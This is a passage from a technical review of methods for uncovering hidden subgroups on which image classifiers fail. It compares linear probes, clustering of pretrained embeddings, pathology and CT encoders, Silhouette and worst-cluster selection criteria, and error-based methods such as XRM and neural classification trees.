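Neither study trained a classifier or checked whether the clusters matched groups on which a classifier fails. For example, an encoder could form coherent clusters of cats by fur colour while the classifier's errors depended on whether the cat was indoors.

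## When a general-purpose embedding misses the attribute that matters

A general-purpose embedding can fail to reveal a hidden group in three ways. The attribute that defines the group may be absent from the embedding. It may be present but outweighed by other features, so the clusters form around those instead. Or the clusters may match a real attribute that is unrelated to the classifier's errors. A new encoder is an obvious remedy only when the attribute is absent.

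### A test for each failure

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict an attribute from frozen embeddings. We can tell the three cases apart by comparing the probe's accuracy with the clusters, and then with the errors of the model under study.

| Failure | Linear probe | Clusters | Model's accuracy across the attribute's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Near chance | Do not match the attribute | Differs |
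| Outweighed | Well above chance | Do not match the attribute | Differs |
| Irrelevant | Well above chance | Match the attribute | About the same |

A probe can recover an attribute that clustering misses because it needs only one direction that separates the attribute's values, even if they lie close together. Suppose two equally common values lie 1 unit apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each. A probe with its threshold halfway between them is right about 98% of the time. If pose splits the same images evenly into two sets 4 units apart, it explains 16 times as much variance as the attribute does, and k-means with two clusters groups the images by pose.

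The probe needs some images labelled for the attribute, so it can only test an existing suspicion. It can also fail because it had too few labels, or because the embedding stores the attribute in a form that a linear boundary cannot separate.

A text prompt can miss an attribute that a probe finds in the same model's embeddings, so a failed prompt doesn't establish that the attribute is absent. *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) used text prompts to test image-text models on CT scans, without training them on the findings. For "medical material", such as implanted devices, a CT model called Merlin scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. In *DALE-CT* (2026), a probe on Merlin's embeddings scored 0.746 for the same finding. Differences between the scans may also have contributed to the gap.

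### Fine distinctions and unfamiliar images

An embedding is most likely to miss the attribute that matters when the groups differ in small details or the images look unlike the pretraining data. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered 26 datasets using encoders trained only on ImageNet. On a collection of plants and animals, the clusters captured much of the information about broad categories such as kingdom and class, but at most 10% of the information about species.

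Poor clusters alone do not show whether the embedding lacked the species information or other features outweighed it. The same is true of BiT's failure to isolate the digit 8. But Lowe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which linear probes also became less accurate as the categories became finer, so self-supervised embeddings seem to lack some of the detail, at least in a linear form.

Whether supervised or self-supervised pretraining worked better depended on how similar the new images were to ImageNet. On ImageNet-like data, clusters from self-supervised encoders scored 9.8 points lower than those from supervised encoders for agreement with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On more distant data, such as faces, tumour tissue and satellite images, they scored 4.1 points higher. These averages exclude one self-supervised method that generally needs further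 training. Fine-tuning the other self-supervised encoders on ImageNet labels raised scores on the ImageNet-like data by 11.1 points and lowered them on the distant data by 5.8. Learning one set of labels evidently removed information, or at least structure, that was useful for other data.

Medicine provides a more direct test of absence, because *DALE-CT* reports probe scores for both DINOv2 and encoders trained on CT scans.

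| Finding | DINOv2 | CT-CLIP | CT-FM | Merlin | COLIPRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical material | 0.632 | 0.494 | 0.651 | 0.746 | 0.834 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.461 | 0.541 | 0.414 | 0.592 | 0.684 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.817 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.864 | 0.888 |
| Emphysema | 0.660 | 0.447 | 0.526 | 0.700 | 0.842 |
| Lung scarring | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.512 | 0.540 |

DINOv2 appears to lack usable information about fluid around the heart, while COLIPRI has some. But training on CT scans doesn't guarantee an improvement. CT-CLIP did worse than DINOv2 on four of these five findings, and DINOv2 had the best score for lung scarring.

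These scores also depend on the probe. When *DALE-CT* retrained the probe, the score for medical material rose from 0.494 to 0.599 with CT-CLIP and from 0.632 to 0.737 with DINOv2. If a score is near chance, it is therefore worth checking the probe before replacing the encoder.

### When the hospital outweighs the tissue

Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on microscope images of tissue. Their embeddings contain information about cancer, but also about the hospital, because laboratories use different stains and scanners. To compare the two, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and calculated

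$$R=\frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

The dataset had 2,000 images of five cancer types from five centres. Given the number of images in each combination of type and centre, two randomly chosen images have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre. An embedding with no information about either would therefore have an index of about 1, and a value below 1 means the centre influences the neighbourhood more than the cancer type does. Neighbours that share both attributes count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the index towards 1 and can make a strong imbalance look mild.

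The table compares this index with the accuracy of linear probes for four of the ten encoders.

| Encoder | Probe for cancer type | Probe for medical centre | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |

In Phikon-v2's embedding, cancer type is outweighed by the centre an image came from. A probe can recover the cancer type, but a two-dimensional plot of the embedding separates the images almost perfectly by centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got an image's cancer type wrong, De Jong and colleagues found that more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image, compared with the 20% expected if the centre had no influence. Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2.

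Whether this is a failure depends on which group someone wants to find. Phikon-v2 may be an excellent choice if a classifier fails on images from one hospital's scanner, but clusters that separate hospitals will not help if the classifier misses a rare type of tumour. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found a similar difference between encoders on skin-cancer slides, where PLIP's embeddings clustered strongly by centre and KEEP's much less so.

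Embeddings of ordinary photographs can also carry traces of the camera and of image processing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for these traces in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. Linear probes on image-text models could distinguish six levels of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy. For one CLIP model, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for a DINOv2 model. The share would be about 50% if camera type had no effect.

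People may photograph different things with their phones, which could account for some of CLIP's 70%. Ramos and colleagues therefore photographed the same subjects with a smartphone and an older camera, making 730 pairs, and used one photograph in each pair to search for the other. Every encoder did worse when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the query, and the drop was largest for image-text models. Self-supervised encoders are probably less sensitive because their augmentations alter colours and sharpness. When Ramos and colleagues added augmentations to image-text training, the camera traces became weaker.

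This makes self-supervised encoders a better choice when camera differences are a distraction, and a worse one when those differences define the hidden group. The same trade-off affects other attributes. Lowe and colleagues found that clusters of house-number photographs followed the colour and font more than the digit. Those clusters would be useful to someone looking for a classifier's failures on unusual fonts.

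Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that embeddings often suppress differences in how an image was acquired. Instead of embeddings, they cluster X-rays by how much of the signal lies at each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine grain. On one hospital system's X-rays, a classifier for fluid around the lungs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.835 overall and 0.645 on the worst group the method found. No group defined by age, sex or view scored below 0.824.

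That slice is less coherent than a cluster of similar scans. Its score matches that of the method's outlier category, which pools every cluster with fewer than ten images. Halimi and colleagues did not cluster embeddings of the same X-rays, so they have not shown that embeddings would miss these cases. Their result still suggests that frequency profiles are worth trying when a scanner effect is suspected and clustering embeddings has found nothing.

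### The network and the layer

Two versions of the same model can differ in how strongly their embeddings reflect an attribute. In *DoubleCCA*, Liu and Lu (2024) used t-SNE to plot CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions. The groups were clearly separate with the ViT-L/14 version but overlapped heavily with the ResNet-50 version. An auditor who tried only the ResNet-50 version might wrongly conclude that CLIP's embeddings don't distinguish the groups.

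Jiang and colleagues found that k-means labelled the worst Waterbirds group far more accurately with the ResNet-50 than with ViT-L/14, so the plots do not establish that ViT-L/14 is better for clustering. T-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, so a plot can show four clearly separated groups even when k-means joins the wrong ones. Zero-shot accuracy does not consistently favour either network. Liu and Lu measured worst-group accuracies of 16.1% for the ResNet-50 and 44.6% for ViT-L/14, while Zhang and Ré found the opposite order. A practitioner has to test the particular network and clustering method together.

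Lowe and colleagues found that architecture also affects how much an image's background influences clustering. They clustered images of objects against backgrounds typical of their class and against random backgrounds. With the self-supervised method DINO, the clusters' match with the object labels was lower for random backgrounds, by 16 points for a ResNet-50 and 11 points for a vision transformer. They suggest that the transformer's attention mechanism lets it focus on the object, whereas the ResNet's embedding mixes object and background.

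Most of the methods discussed so far use the next-to-last layer or a model's final image embedding. GramClust, which Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, introduced, uses an intermediate layer instead. They start with VGG-19, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and train it on the task for one epoch. They then take its activations at conv5_1, the first convolutional layer of the last block, and compute a Gram matrix for each image:

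$$G=\frac{1}{M}\,\phi^\top\phi$$

φ has one row for each of the M positions in the image and one column for each channel. Each channel responds to a particular visual pattern, and an entry of G measures how strongly two channels respond at the same positions. Image style transfer uses matrices like G to represent texture and colour without the layout of the scene.

Suppose one channel responds to blue and another to ripples. In a photograph of a lake, both respond with strength 1 in the same half of the image. In a photograph of rippled sand under a blue sky, blue responds in one half and ripples in the other. Each channel averages 0.5 in both images, so average pooling, which ResNets use to produce their final embedding, gives both images the same values for these channels. The Gram matrix entry for blue and ripples, which averages the product of the two channels over the image, is 0.5 for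 the lake and 0 for the sand.

This suits backgrounds because a background covers much of the image and its texture matters more than its layout. Roburin and colleagues shrink the matrices with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, run k-means with two clusters on the whole training set, and split each cluster by class. They then train a ResNet-50 with GroupDRO.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA. For COCO-on-Places, which consists of objects pasted onto several kinds of scene, it gives accuracy on test images with random backgrounds.

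| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.0% | 42.4% | 71.9% |
| ResNet-50, next-to-last layer | 76.2% | 53.7% | 71.6% |
| VGG-19, mean and variance of each channel | 85.3% | 69.8% | 71.4% |
| VGG-19, Gram matrices | 85.3% | 77.9% | 72.4% |
| True groups | 83.9% | 85.7% | 79.0% |

The ResNet-50 row doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. Its results match those listed for GEORGE, so the network and the clustering procedure probably changed as well. The two VGG-19 rows, which use the same layer, are a better comparison. Surprisingly, Gram matrices added 8 points on CelebA but made no difference on Waterbirds, the dataset they seem best suited to. On Waterbirds, the layer's means and variances were already enough to separate land from water.

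Accuracy also depended on the layer's depth. Clusters built from conv5_1 alone matched the true background for 93.4% of images in the balanced Waterbirds validation set. Shallower layers did worse, as did all five tested layers combined. The useful information was therefore texture as a fairly deep layer represents it, rather than simple colour or edges.

The gain on COCO-on-Places was small. When Roburin and colleagues tuned the training settings using the clusters instead of true group labels, the result rose to 73.2%, still well below the 79.0% obtained with true groups. Two clusters can hardly separate several kinds of scene, so the number of clusters may have limited the result more than the features.

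### Real clusters that do not explain the errors

In a cardiomegaly study, Bissoto and colleagues found that frontal and lateral X-rays rarely shared a cluster. Yet the classifier was 87% accurate on both views, with a sensitivity of 47% on frontal images and 45% on lateral ones. The embedding had separated the images by view, which explained almost none of the variation in performance. Among the clusters made up mainly of lateral images, accuracy ranged from 83% to 91%, so the errors there must have depended on something else that the recorded metadata did not fully capture.

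Results were similar for skin lesions. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* found that clusters corresponded closely to visual traits such as lesion colour and area, but grouping the images directly by those traits did not reproduce the large accuracy gaps between clusters. An auditor who named a cluster after its most visible trait would therefore have a poor explanation for its errors, even though the name fit the images.

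CAPRA, a method by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, starts from attributes that clinicians already have names for, such as age, image quality and the direction of an X-ray. It trains a model to predict each attribute from the image and uses a small set of labelled images to correct the predicted probabilities. The predictions then serve as proxies when the real metadata are missing. Each attribute k gets a weight

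$$\alpha_k=\frac{u_k\Delta_k}{\sum_j u_j\Delta_j}$$

where $u_k$ measures how reliably the model predicts the attribute and $\Delta_k$ how much the audited classifier's performance differs across its values. (The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

Suppose image quality has a reliability of 0.9 but a performance gap of only 2 points, while age has a reliability of 0.6 and a gap of 18 points. Multiplying reliability by gap gives 1.8 for image quality and 10.8 for age, so age gets 86% of the weight. An attribute that is easy to detect but unrelated to the errors gets almost no weight. This pattern appeared on BRSET, a set of retinal photographs, where image quality had the highest reliability but age had the largest gap and the largest weight.

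Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with those found by clustering image features and by ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the regions that influenced a classifier. Agreement is the share of images that matched the attribute most closely linked to failure, and the gap is the difference in performance between the resulting groups.

| Source of the groups | Agreement, BRSET | Gap, BRSET | Agreement, CheXpert | Gap, CheXpert |
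|---|---|---|---|---|
| True metadata | 100% | 4.9 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Image features | 37.6% | 38.6 | 72.2% | 81.3 |
| ExMap | 37.4% | 36.3 | 84.2% | 63.1 |
| CAPRA | 83.3% | 19.0 | 70.5% | 22.5 |

On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, ExMap matched the direction of the X-ray better than CAPRA did, so its clusters reflected a real attribute. But performance differed by 63.1 points between ExMap's clusters, ten times the gap between X-rays grouped by their true direction. A clinician who attributed the 63.1-point gap to the direction of the X-ray would be wrong about most of it.

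This supports the claim that a cluster can be real yet clinically unhelpful, but it is weaker evidence that CAPRA is better at finding failures. CAPRA learned from labels for the attributes used to score it, while the image clusters were formed without those labels. Li and colleagues count a smaller gap as better, whereas Bissoto and colleagues look for clusters with large gaps. The table measures agreement with metadata, and no clinician judged whether the groups were useful.

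Using CAPRA's groups or weights in existing robust-training methods raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was on CheXpert, where the accuracy of the method with the best baseline fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies do not recover the true metadata exactly. More fundamentally, CAPRA can miss a failure nobody has thought of, because someone has to propose each attribute and label some examples of it.

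### Would a larger or more specialised encoder help?

A specialised encoder can capture an attribute that a general one misses. COLIPRI did so for several CT findings, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites evidence that Phikon's pretraining on pathology images worked better than pretraining on ImageNet. When a properly trained probe fails to detect a subtle medical difference, a specialised encoder is a sensible first thing to try.

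But specialised training can also strengthen the features that outweigh the attribute. De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders trained on pathology, and nine gave more weight to the hospital than to the cancer type. Newer versions were not consistently better. UNI2-h improved on UNI, but Phikon-v2 had a lower index than Phikon.

Choosing an embedding by model size is no more reliable. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology encoders on images with realistic distortions. Larger models brought diminishing returns, and mid-sized ones such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or outperformed larger ones. The tests measured classification, not clustering, but they give little reason to expect size alone to make the right attribute dominate the embedding.

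Choosing an encoder by its robustness to hospital differences is more promising. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 encoders and found a similar order across three datasets (correlation about 0.90). It also warns that the pooled index used by de Jong and colleagues can hide a vulnerable subset of images. This matters for rare groups, because tissue type could dominate neighbourhoods on average while hospital still dominates the neighbourhoods of the few images of interest.

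Further training can change how strongly an embedding encodes different attributes. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) adapts ten encoders and evaluates them on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains from making encoders less sensitive to stains and scanners. Such training should help to reveal biological groups. But if the classifier fails on one scanner, the same training would weaken the scanner information that the auditor needs. Similarly, removing class information can help only if that information was obscuring the hidden groups.

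No external encoder ensures that the clusters are relevant to a particular model's errors, so the combined methods add the classifier's predictions. Even with those predictions, replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP barely changed the purity of the clusters in the chest X-ray experiments of *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*.

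## Choosing a representation without group labels

Without group labels, a practitioner can't compare embeddings by worst-group accuracy, because computing it requires the labels that the clusters are meant to replace. With labels, the practitioner could cluster each candidate embedding, train a robust network on each set of clusters, and keep the embedding that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images.

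Selecting a model without group labels can greatly reduce its worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven training methods on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Choosing settings and stopping points by overall validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the methods' average worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. Group labels mattered much less during training. The best method that trained without them averaged 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for GroupDRO, which uses them. These experiments did not compare embeddings, but choosing one is the same kind of decision.

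Published scores often don't reflect the accuracy lost by selecting a model without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best saved version of every method by its true worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but someone without group labels should expect lower scores.

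### The Silhouette score

The usual label-free measure is the Silhouette score, which Sohoni and colleagues used in GEORGE. For an example i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score for a clustering is an average of s(i). It ranges from −1 to 1, and is high when clusters are compact and far apart.

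Suppose four blond faces differ only in pose and gender. The two poses lie 4 units apart and the two genders 1 unit apart, so the faces form the corners of a rectangle. If we cluster them by pose, each face is 1 unit from its partner and 4.06 units, on average, from the other two, which gives a score of 0.75. If we cluster them by gender, those distances are 4 and 2.56, and the score is −0.36. Clustering by pose scores higher even if the classifier fails on every man, because the formula doesn't include the classifier's errors.

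On real data, the Silhouette score was misleading. Sohoni and colleagues found that BiT clusters scored much lower than task-trained clusters on every dataset. Their automatic selection would therefore have rejected BiT, even though its clusters on CelebA matched blond men far better and led to a much more robust network.

The number of dimensions probably explains part of this. On CelebA, the comparison was between a one-dimensional loss component and 2,048-dimensional BiT vectors. Distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added, which pushes the Silhouette score towards zero (Wang and Ye, 2024, *Deep Clustering Evaluation*).

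If two groups have centres 6 units apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 around each, the score in one dimension is about 0.8. Adding 2,047 dimensions of noise with the same standard deviation makes the average distance about 64.0 within a group and 64.3 between groups, so the score drops to about 0.004. A threshold halfway between the centres would still sort 99.9% of the examples correctly. Real embeddings have fewer independent directions, so the drop would be smaller, but BiT's score would still fall for the same reason.

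Wang and Ye also prove, more generally, that a score can rank clusterings correctly within each of two embedding spaces but fail to identify the better of two clusterings from different spaces. The proof assumes that changing the space can shift the score by more than changing the clustering does. For example, a network that places its clusters far apart but misassigns a few examples near the boundary could score higher than one that assigns every example correctly but places its clusters closer together.

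Their remedy is to score every clustering in several spaces, keep the spaces that rank the clusterings similarly, and combine the scores. A clustering then no longer has the advantage of being scored only in the space that produced it. However, agreement between spaces is weak evidence that a clustering matches the hidden groups. If pose dominates most of the candidate embeddings, they will agree on clusters of poses.

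The Silhouette score is more useful for choosing between versions of one network's features. On Waterbirds, the loss component scored higher than a UMAP projection of the same features and also led to better worst-group accuracy.

### Accuracy on the worst cluster

Another option is to treat the clusters as groups and measure the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of them. Unlike the Silhouette score, this measure depends on the classifier's predictions. Sohoni and colleagues compared it with the true worst-group accuracy for ERM and for GEORGE, using clusters of task-trained embeddings.

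| Dataset | Classifier | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Waterbirds | GEORGE | 95.7% | 78.3% | 76.2% |
| U-MNIST | ERM | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| U-MNIST | GEORGE | 97.9% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | ERM | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | GEORGE | 94.6% | 70.8% | 53.7% |

Worst-cluster accuracy was closer than overall accuracy to the true figure in five of the six rows, and the two were equally far from it in the sixth, GEORGE on U-MNIST. Worst-cluster accuracy correctly ranked GEORGE above ERM on all three datasets, but it was a less reliable measure of the size of the improvement. On Waterbirds, it rose by 1.5 points from ERM to GEORGE, while the true figure rose by 13.

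Worst-cluster accuracy also worked well for deciding when to stop training, at least with a balanced validation set. On Waterbirds, GEORGE reached 83.3% when Sohoni and colleagues chose the saved version of the model by worst-cluster accuracy, and 83.8% when they used the true groups. Roburin and colleagues similarly tuned GramClust on its own pseudo-groups.

Comparing embeddings is harder, because changing the embedding changes the clusters and therefore the worst-cluster accuracy. On CelebA, switching to BiT clusters lowered it from 56.7% to 33.9% for the same ERM classifier. A lower accuracy doesn't show that an embedding is better at finding groups, since a cluster made up entirely of mistakes would have an accuracy of zero and need not correspond to any group. Retraining on each set of clusters and choosing the embedding with the higher worst-cluster accuracy favours meaningless clusters,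 because accuracy on large random subsets of a class is close to the class average.

On CelebA, the second rule would have led to the right choice. After retraining, worst-cluster accuracy was 83.3% with BiT clusters and 70.8% with task-trained ones, and true worst-group accuracy was 87.3% and 53.7%, respectively. This is one dataset, and each network was evaluated on its own clusters. A fairer test would score both networks on both sets of clusters, although the group that matters may be missing from both sets.

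An even simpler criterion is accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared ways to decide, without group labels, when to stop training. Choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across six datasets, while choosing it by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. On CelebA, the reductions were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

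Worst-class accuracy is a good safeguard against a badly trained network, but it changes little when accuracy on the hidden group changes. Men make up 6% of blond faces, so raising accuracy on them from 40% to 90% adds only 3 points to accuracy on the blond class. A small improvement on blond women would raise it by the same amount.

### A small validation set with group labels

Sohoni and colleagues suggest labelling the groups in a small validation set and checking which clusters match them best. A modest number of labels is enough to detect a large difference. Suppose someone records the gender of 500 blond faces from CelebA, about 29 of them men. At the precision and recall reported for GEORGE, the best BiT cluster would contain about 20 of the men and one or two women, while the best task-trained cluster would contain about 25 men and 155 women.

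Estimating final accuracy takes more labels. If a network is right about 85% of blond men, an accuracy estimate from 29 of them has a standard error of nearly seven points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods on small datasets whose validation images had the same strong correlation as the training images. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable.

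*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a more optimistic result from reweighting training with a set of reference examples. On Waterbirds, the method reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy with about 60 reference examples, compared with 90.9% in the standard setup. But it also uses a group-annotated validation set to select models, so it may need more than 60 labels in total. A version without group annotations reached 89.3%, helped by Waterbirds' balanced validation set.

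Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) object in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that needing group labels defeats the purpose of inferring groups. Anyone who has these labels could retrain the network's last layer on them directly. Garg and colleagues list 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA for this approach, which is about as good as GEORGE with BiT clusters on CelebA.

The objection is persuasive when the labelled groups are the ones of interest and there are enough examples to train on. It is weaker when the goal is to find groups that nobody has labelled, but the labels then help only indirectly, since an embedding that separates men from women well may still fail to separate images from different cameras.

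### Why images and class labels cannot settle the choice

A better score would not fully solve the problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that images and class labels alone are not enough to determine which features predict the label reliably and which are spurious.

Their example uses handwritten digits, each with a shape, a colour and a label, from two sources mixed together. In the first version, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. Colour is the spurious attribute because its match rate differs between sources. In the second version, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, so shape is spurious.

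The two versions are identical once the sources are mixed in equal parts. In both, shape and colour both match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and each of the other three combinations also has the same probability in the two versions. An algorithm given only the mixture must treat the versions alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the test images so that the spurious attribute matches the label in 10% of them. EIIL infers groups from the behaviour of a biased network. IRM looks for features whose relationship with the label is stable, and requires the source of every example.

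| Method | Shape is reliable | Colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the sources given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the biased network relies on the spurious attribute. This assumption was correct in the first version, so EIIL did well, but it made EIIL fail in the second.

Choosing an embedding is one way to supply such an assumption. Clustering within each class groups images by the attribute that dominates the embedding, such as colour or shape, and GroupDRO then pushes the final network to rely less on that attribute. With a task-trained embedding, the assumption is that the attribute the classifier relies on is the harmful one. With a self-supervised embedding, it is that the important attribute survives the augmentations and stands out visually, and with a CLIP embedding, that captions tend to mention the attribute. The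 proof still applies to encoders pretrained on more images, because a fixed encoder gives the same vectors, and hence the same clusters, in both versions.

Additional information can help where a better encoder cannot. Lin and colleagues use variables recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph, to infer the sources. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, compare the training data with a second dataset that has a different mix of groups. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier for the spurious attribute by maximising

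$$I(y;\hat y_s)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat y_s)\big)$$

Here $\hat y_s$ is the predicted attribute. The first term rewards attributes that predict the label in the training data, and the second rewards those whose relationship with the label changes between the datasets. If 95% of birds over water are waterbirds in the training data but only 50% are in the comparison data, the second term is 0.49 for the water background. It is zero for the bird's shape if shape predicts the label equally well in both datasets.

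Han and Zou say the comparison data are easy to obtain and might even come from resampling the training set unevenly. If Lin and colleagues are right, resampling alone cannot reveal which attribute is spurious, because it adds no information. Data from a second hospital or a later year would be more useful.

### Using mistakes instead of clusters

Some methods don't need an embedding to cluster because they sort examples by whether a network classifies them correctly. Neural classification trees, which Garg and colleagues proposed in June 2026, first train a network on the class labels for one to three epochs. They then split each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of mistakes, and train the network to predict the branches. These branches can be split again in the same way. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives both a class and a guess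 at the group.

To show why mistakes should contain many minority examples, Garg and colleagues assume that the first network mostly predicts from the spurious attribute. Let ρ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute matches their class, and ε the probability that the network's prediction departs from the attribute. The network is then wrong on a share ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority, so

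$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 0.049/(0.019 + 0.049), or 72%, of the mistakes. That is 14 times their share of the whole dataset. But if the network departs from the attribute 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), they make up only 17% of the mistakes.

The measured branches were less pure than the 72% example. On Waterbirds test images, 82.2% of landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch, and 92.3% of landbirds on land went to the easy one. At those rates, the hard branch would receive about 151 of the training set's 184 landbirds on water and up to 269 of its 3,498 landbirds on land. The rare group might then make up only 36% of the landbirds in that branch, close to the 33% precision of GEORGE's best cluster. The trees still reached 88.0% worst-group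 accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels, well above GEORGE with task-trained clusters.

The method also decides how deep to grow the tree without group labels. It sorts validation images by the second-level branch that the network predicts for them, and takes the lowest accuracy on any branch as a pseudo-worst-group accuracy. It accepts a deeper tree only if

$$\text{new value}\ \ge\ p^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

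where $p^\star$ is the best value so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ the number of images in the worst branch. With a best value of 82% and 100 images in that branch, a deeper tree must score at least 74.5%. The tolerance keeps sampling noise from ending the process too soon.

During training, pseudo-worst-group accuracy ranked saved versions of the network in much the same order as true worst-group accuracy on CelebA (rank correlation 0.92), coloured MNIST (0.90) and Waterbirds (0.87). The correlation was only 0.43 on U-MNIST, where the first network already recognises many of the rare 8s, so the hard branch is a poor proxy for them. The rule shares a limitation with worst-cluster accuracy because the network's own branches define the groups used to judge it.

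Earlier methods based on a network's mistakes also had a selection problem. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to examples that a briefly trained network gets wrong, so its groups depend on when that network stops training. Pezeshki and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 48.3% without them.

Their alternative, XRM, uses mistakes on held-out examples:

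1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. Let each network predict labels for the half it does not train on. If a prediction disagrees with the label, replace the label with the prediction with probability $(p-1/C)\,C/(C-1)$, where p is the network's confidence and C the number of classes.
3. Continue training both networks on the changed labels.
4. Divide each class into the examples that both networks classify correctly and those that at least one gets wrong, judged by the original labels.

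With two classes, a mistake made with 90% confidence has an 80% chance of changing the label, and one made with 60% confidence has a 20% chance. If one network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the other will probably be trained on that false label, which makes it rely more on the background too. Holding out half the data matters because a network can only memorise the exceptions it trains on.

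Pezeshki and colleagues choose the XRM settings that change the most labels. Like FACTS's variance criterion, this tunes a biased network without group labels. On Waterbirds, nearly all the changed labels were on images from the two smallest groups. In other datasets, mislabelled or ambiguous images could also raise the number of changed labels.

GroupDRO with XRM's groups reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human annotations. These results are a strong argument against searching for the best embedding to cluster if the only goal is a robust classifier on data like these.

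XRM still relies on the spurious attribute being the easier one to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on both versions of the coloured digits. XRM's groups raised accuracy from 37% to 71% when shape was the reliable feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was the reliable feature.

Recording only whether the network classified each example correctly can also discard useful information. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) compared selecting examples by loss with selecting them by misclassification. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.4% with selection by loss and 77.8% with selection by misclassification, but the two were about equal on CelebA.

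### Several minority groups in one class

The clearest loss is that XRM can't tell minority groups apart, because it divides each class into only two parts and every kind of exception falls into the same one. On coloured MNIST, where each class has one usual colour and four unusual ones, Garg and colleagues' hard branches contained 83.7% of the unusually coloured digits, with the four unusual colours about equally represented in each branch.

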